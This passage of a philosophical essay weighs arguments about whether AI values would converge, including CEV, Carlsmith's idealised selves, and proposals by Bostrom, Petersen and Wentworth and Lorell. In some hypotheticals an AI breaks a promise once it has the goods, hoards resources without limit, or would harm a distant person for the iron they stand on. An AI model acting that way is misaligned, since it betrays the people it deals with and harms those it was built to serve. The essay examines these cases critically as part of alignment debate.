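Pooling judgements can also make error more likely. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. People who share a culture also tend to make the same mistakes, so their judgements aren't independent. The reader was therefore correct that CEV could leave out something right. That is a reason to be cautious about CEV, but it doesn't make one person's volition safer.

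Yudkowsky also appealed to fairness. He called the programmers of such an AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagined members of al-Qaeda building a superintelligence, with enough moral caution to fear their own mistakes, and asked what advice he could give them that he would also accept from them. "Adopt my values" fails because each side would refuse it from the other. "Extrapolate everybody" might work, and would give the two sides less to fight over. He added that a collective procedure can later decide to let each person have their own wish, while a system that starts with separate individual wishes cannot go back and rewrite the rules for how they interact.

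Fairness and peace are human concerns, so CEV has a framework as well. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Ishaan's definition would solve the reader's problem, because if "right" means what humanity's CEV endorses, CEV can't leave out anything right. But then CEV can't be wrong either, just as the calculator that shows whatever it shows can't be wrong. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this in 2004, when he said he could only take the reply he would give with more knowledge and better thinking, and "call it the right answer". By 2008 he denied that something becomes right because people end up calling it right. CEV fits this later view if it resembles the calculator that works out what another calculator would show. That requires the extrapolated people to be thinking about lives and happiness, and the AI to follow their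 thinking correctly.

CEV also needs people to agree, and it is not clear how far they would. In ChrisHallquist's discussion, a reader called lukeprog said that Yudkowsky had shown how something like moral realism could be possible in a physical universe, but hadn't really argued that people's values would converge if they had better information and more time to think. A commenter in 2008 had made a similar point about the "psychological unity of humankind", which Yudkowsky often relied on. All humans are nearly alike compared with the full range of possible minds, but they may still have serious moral differences. The commenter feared that finding out how serious these are might take so much data that it would be easier just to build the AI.

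Another reader asked what happens if human values still conflict after extrapolation. Yudkowsky's "right" would then refer to nothing, although people in such a world would surely still mean something by the word. As an engineering matter, Yudkowsky had already written that if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must fail visibly and safely. That might protect people from a bad AI, but it doesn't answer the objection to his theory of what "right" means.

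The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that even complete agreement would settle the matter. He examines the view, which he had found attractive, that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. A version of him that knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines that this "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something that the present Joe can't understand and that probably isn't conscious. The present Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. The question is whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

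On this view there is no independent fact about value to check an idealised person against, so what is valuable depends on which way of idealising people is correct. Full information doesn't settle which way that is. A novel with no false statements might turn an altruist into an egoist, and it is unclear whether the idealised person should read it. People's present wishes about how to improve themselves often conflict. Asking their improved selves is circular, since a thoroughly brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are "candidate advisors", and that people still have to choose how far to listen to them. Even if every method led to the same idealised self, a person could refuse to obey it.

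In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a partial safeguard against cases like galaxy Joe. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and he wanted it to be easier for very distant selves to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thought this would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecake, but perhaps not encouraging them to fill their lives with it. By the same rule, galaxy Joe might be able to save a few mirrors but couldn't replace the puppies with them.

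The rule is sensible, but somebody has to choose it, along with the rest of the procedure. Yudkowsky asked Roko why anyone should care whether a value is universal. Carlsmith similarly asks why anyone should care what this particular idealised self would want. A supporter of CEV can answer by pointing to things they already care about, such as fairness or not acting on a mistake, but they can't say that the extrapolation chose the procedure for them.

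## Can later defences of universal values for AI escape the argument?

Roko gave up his proposal, but other writers kept looking for values that AIs of any origin might come to share. To judge their ideas, it helps to ask which fact they take to be objective and what makes that fact a reason to value something. Roko's fact was that nearly all agents find certain things useful. Only his own feeling that universality matters made this a reason to value those things, and Yudkowsky attacked that step.

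### Promoting means to ends

In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong grouped Roko's UIVs with Hollerith's goal system zero, Omohundro's drives and CEV as "convergence theories". The contributor thought that in each theory an AI repeatedly revises its values, the revisions get smaller, and AIs that started with different values end up with much the same ones. The contributor wanted to avoid unpleasant surprises, such as the possibility that a superintelligence would absorb all of human moral philosophy and then, instead of conquering death, insist on reducing humanity to a few hundred thousand hunter-gatherers.

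Yudkowsky complained in the comments that CEV has nothing to do with convergence among all possible minds. A separate comment pointed out that Omohundro was predicting what AIs will do, not saying what is right. The grouping is certainly loose, but the contributor, who doesn't discuss "Invisible Frameworks", gave an argument for turning means into ends that Roko hadn't made.

The argument is that an AI should compare value systems by the choices they produce and ignore the reasoning behind them. Suppose an AI's old values allow people to take private revenge on muggers when the courts fail, while a simpler new system forbids it. The old values give the AI a reason not to switch. But if the AI has put up cameras and reformed the courts so well that they never fail, both systems produce the same choice in every case that will arise, and the AI can switch without loss. In the same way, an AI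 could start to value resources for their own sake, as long as resources are useful in every situation it will face.

The objective fact in this argument is that two value systems recommend the same choices. The AI's reason to switch comes from its old values, which would be satisfied just as well afterwards. A paperclip maximiser could accept this argument without caring about universality, so Yudkowsky's main objection doesn't apply to it.

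This defence has a problem when a means stops being useful. Suppose an AI wants exactly 1,000 paperclips, each of which takes a gram of steel. If it also comes to value steel for its own sake, its behaviour doesn't change until it has 1,000 grams. After that, it goes on collecting steel forever, whereas without the new value it would have made its paperclips and stopped. Cases like this are common, because a means is often useful only until the agent has what it wanted.

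An AI with an unlimited goal has a similar problem. Suppose its resources double every century and it has ten centuries. It saves for nine, turning 1 unit into 512, so that it can spend everything on making people happy in the tenth. A version that values each unit of resources more than the happiness it buys would behave the same way for nine centuries, but would keep the 512 units in the tenth.

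The AI could value resources in themselves so little that this never changes a choice, but then the promotion does nothing except perhaps save the AI some calculation. If the promotion does change a choice, the new choice is no better by the AI's old values and may be much worse.

The contributor also needed a long series of revisions to add up to something the original agent would accept. The post leaves the proof as an exercise, but the claim doesn't follow. One of the contributor's examples is a student who gives everything she owns to the poor and joins an ashram. Suppose that at 18 she gives nothing to charity. She thinks giving a tenth of her income would be better, but giving away everything would be worse than giving nothing. She starts giving a tenth, and the experience convinces her that giving everything would be best. She approves of each change both before and after making it,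 but at 18 she would rather have stayed as she was than end up in the ashram.

Requiring every change to satisfy the old values also works against convergence. A paperclip maximiser and a Pebblesorter that both follow this rule will keep valuing paperclips and prime heaps respectively. They may look alike for a million years while they gather resources, but they will then use those resources differently.

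Hollerith said he cared only about permanent effects, which he defined more carefully as effects that cause nothing else. Which effects meet this definition depends on the causal structure of the world, so the question has an objective answer. When a reader asked why he cared about them, Hollerith replied that a system of values is a definition and that he was loyal to this one. He had stopped trying to persuade people to adopt it, and he suggested that the reader simply conclude that people on the internet have very different values. Yudkowsky's argument is no objection to this position, because Hollerith has already conceded the argument's conclusion.

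### Prediction without promotion

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the observation about useful means only to make predictions. Like Omohundro, he expects agents with a wide range of final goals to try to stay in existence and keep those goals. But he thinks more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

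Bostrom remarks that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people today, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. By Roko's test, filing a tax return qualifies as valuable in itself about as well as creativity does.

Moral realism wouldn't necessarily change this. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. Bostrom quotes other work by Yudkowsky but doesn't discuss "Invisible Frameworks", so his paper parallels it rather than replying to it.

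He does describe some cases in which an agent would change its own final goals. In one, the agent benefits from making a means into an end. Suppose an AI wants goods worth 10 to it, and the seller asks for a payment of 4 after delivery. Once the AI has the goods, it has no reason to keep its promise to pay. The seller foresees this and refuses to deal, so the AI gets nothing. If the AI makes promise-keeping a final goal and lets the seller verify the change, it gets the goods, pays, and gains 6. The change helps because the seller responds to the AI's values as well as to its choices.

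The AI's original goals give it a reason to make this change, and that reason would disappear if nobody could inspect the AI's values. Bostrom's other cases are similar. For example, an AI might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. The AI never adopts a value in these cases merely because most agents find it useful.

### Could an AI reason its way to ethics?

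The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks intelligence may bring ethical goals with it more often than Bostrom allows. He cites other texts by Yudkowsky, including the one on CEV, but not this post. He begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap as soon as anyone uses them. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so an AI with a complicated goal will have to learn what its goal is.

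An AI seems unable to correct its own goal because of what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma", after the philosopher David Hume. If the AI corrects its goal to meet some standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen's way out is coherence, which means adjusting beliefs and goals until they fit together. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide the AI's reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

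He then argues from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She is at war with herself.
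2. Software can copy and split itself, so an AI will see no sharp line between its own future self and a separate successor that shares its goals.
3. Just as the AI directs its successors, its designers directed it. What they wanted therefore bears on what its own goal is, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers and everyone else. The AI will therefore look for coherence among all creatures' goals, and Petersen thinks that doing this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

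Coherence is a framework in Yudkowsky's sense, even if it isn't a goal, because it determines which arguments will change the AI's values. But Petersen states it openly, and he claims only that an AI which has to learn a complicated goal will need it, not that it would move every possible mind. Yudkowsky can't refute this by describing a mind that ignores coherence, since Petersen is talking about the minds that people are likely to build.

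The weak point is the step from coherence to ethics. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Roman emperor like Caligula could seek as much suffering as possible and be perfectly coherent. The later steps are meant to make such a case unlikely for an AI, but they don't succeed. Even without a sharp line between its own goals and other people's, an AI could weight them very differently. It could give its own goals a weight of 1, its designers' goals a half, the goals of the people who taught the designers a quarter, and so on, so that someone ten steps away would get 1/1024. This arrangement is coherent, but it would give the AI little reason to spare that person if it could use the iron they were standing on.

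Step 3 also reverses a relation that may hold in only one direction. An AI has a reason to pass its goals on to its successors, because they will then help achieve those goals. It doesn't automatically have a similar reason to obey its predecessors. Similarly, a woman can understand why her parents wanted her to run the family farm and still choose to become a dentist.

Petersen's argument is stronger when an AI really is unsure of its goal. He discusses a design in which the AI considers many possible goals and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose it gives 70% to "only usable paperclips count" and 30% to "anything shaped like a paperclip counts". It can make 100 usable clips or 300 that are too small to hold paper. The usable clips count under both goals, so they score 100. The tiny ones score 0.3 × 300 = 90, so the AI makes the usable ones. If the probabilities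 were 60% and 40%, the tiny clips would score 120, and the AI would make those instead.

The AI's ethics therefore depend heavily on the criterion it uses to adjust the probabilities. An AI that looks for what its designers meant will study them carefully, while one that looks for the most literal reading of its instructions may not. Petersen acknowledges that nobody knows how to specify this criterion in detail. Whoever does specify it will be choosing the AI's framework.

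Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He notes that his argument depends on many plausible claims all being true, and that it would not apply to an AI with a simple, exactly specified goal. Even 30% seems high if an AI can be coherent while caring very little about strangers.

### Norms that an AI might have reasons to follow

Values might also become universal by agreement. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, describes morality as the norms behind a community's praise and blame, corrected for obvious mistakes. Families, professions and humanity as a whole all have such norms. At the highest level, a "cosmic host" may also set norms, meaning whichever beings have the most influence on the largest scale. They could be alien civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the owners of a computer simulation we live in. Bostrom (2024),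 in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that people have reason to build AI that respects these beings' norms. He doesn't discuss Yudkowsky's post in either draft.

If the host exists, what it has agreed on is a matter of fact. Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to care about that agreement. It is prudent for a worker to pay attention to what the senior manager wants, even if only the junior manager can give the worker orders, because the senior manager influences the junior one. And if everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if they are strong enough to get their way.

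A paperclip maximiser can act on the prudential reasons without changing what it values. Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognise the moral reasons too, but he acknowledges that they may comply with those only if they have intrinsic moral motivation. Yudkowsky had made much the same distinction between agreeing with a fact and being moved by it.

Humans show a similar gap. Bostrom suggests that psychopaths may be able to predict which acts other people will condemn about as well as anyone, while lacking the motivation that most people have internalised. In his account of how people acquire this motivation, they can come to value something for its own sake because it reliably leads to rewards, with the help of emotions and other human tendencies. So means do sometimes become ends, but this happens through learning and doesn't require anyone to be convinced by an argument for the change.

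Bostrom adds that if moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, the host probably knows more about it than humans do, as it would about nearly everything else. This is a good reason for humility if the host studies what humans call morality, but a host made up of very advanced Pebblesorters would mainly know about prime numbers instead.

The prudential reasons apply even if the two sides don't share a morality. Roko imagined a mediator who tells humans and Pebblesorters, at war over a galaxy, that they don't really disagree. A better mediator would talk about what the war would destroy. Suppose the whole galaxy is worth 100 to each side, a share of it is worth proportionally less, and fighting would destroy 40. With even chances of winning, each side expects 30 from the war, while an equal split gives each of them 50. Both should accept the split, even though neither cares about the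 other's values.

The terms depend on power, however. If the Pebblesorters have a 90% chance of winning, they expect 54 from the war and will refuse an equal split. A split of 70 to 30 would still be better than war for both sides, since the humans expect only 6 from fighting. But if the Pebblesorters were certain to win at no cost, they would have no prudential reason to leave the humans anything.

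*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 analysis, draws a related distinction between norms, which rest on mutual expectations and restraint, and domination, where the stronger side can impose a rule at almost no loss to itself. If advanced civilisations differ greatly in power, the moral case for obeying the host gets weaker, even if obeying becomes more prudent. The analysis also lists what Bostrom's argument has to assume, including that such civilisations can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos, and that a superintelligence could discover these preferences. Some civilisations might prefer to hide or not care what happens elsewhere.

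The same analysis reports early tests of how large language models respond to these ideas. Different families of models tended towards different views, and their responses tended to stay human-centred even when the testers gave them written principles that weren't. These models learned from human writing, so the tests provide little evidence about minds with other origins. But they give a reason to doubt that an AI will adopt a cosmic point of view just because somebody describes one.

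### An AI without a final goal

The recent proposal closest to Roko's is Wentworth and Lorell's *Instrumental goals are a different and friendlier kind of thing than terminal goals* (2025), which doesn't mention Roko or Yudkowsky's post. It begins with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if they have to go out for cocoa powder first, they will be careful not to break the eggs on the way, because they still need the eggs for the cake. A goal that is only a means is limited by the rest of the plan, since achieving it at the plan's expense would be pointless.

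In a restaurant these limits protect other people too. A chef who bakes the cake to help the restaurant succeed will leave clean plates and counter space for the other chefs, and will put the eggs where the others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that treats all its goals this way, with no terminal goal at the top. It would avoid interfering with things nearly everyone needs, and so with most people's plans. They hope it would also be predictable and open about what it is doing.

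Wentworth and Lorell rely on almost the same objective fact as Roko, but they don't expect an AI to find it persuasive. They want designers to build an AI that respects such things, because people would be safer with it. Their reason is openly a human one, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't refute their proposal. Their AI would also leave resources for others to use, whereas one that followed Roko's values would gather them.

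This approach might not work outside the example. The chefs all want the same restaurant to succeed, but other people often have opposing goals. Keeping the knives sharp and within reach helps every cook, including one who plans to stab a colleague. The designers would have to decide whose plans the AI should make room for, and they couldn't settle that by asking what is useful. The AI might also neglect things that people value only for their own sake, such as a wedding photograph on the restaurant wall, even though it would protect the plates and the counter space.
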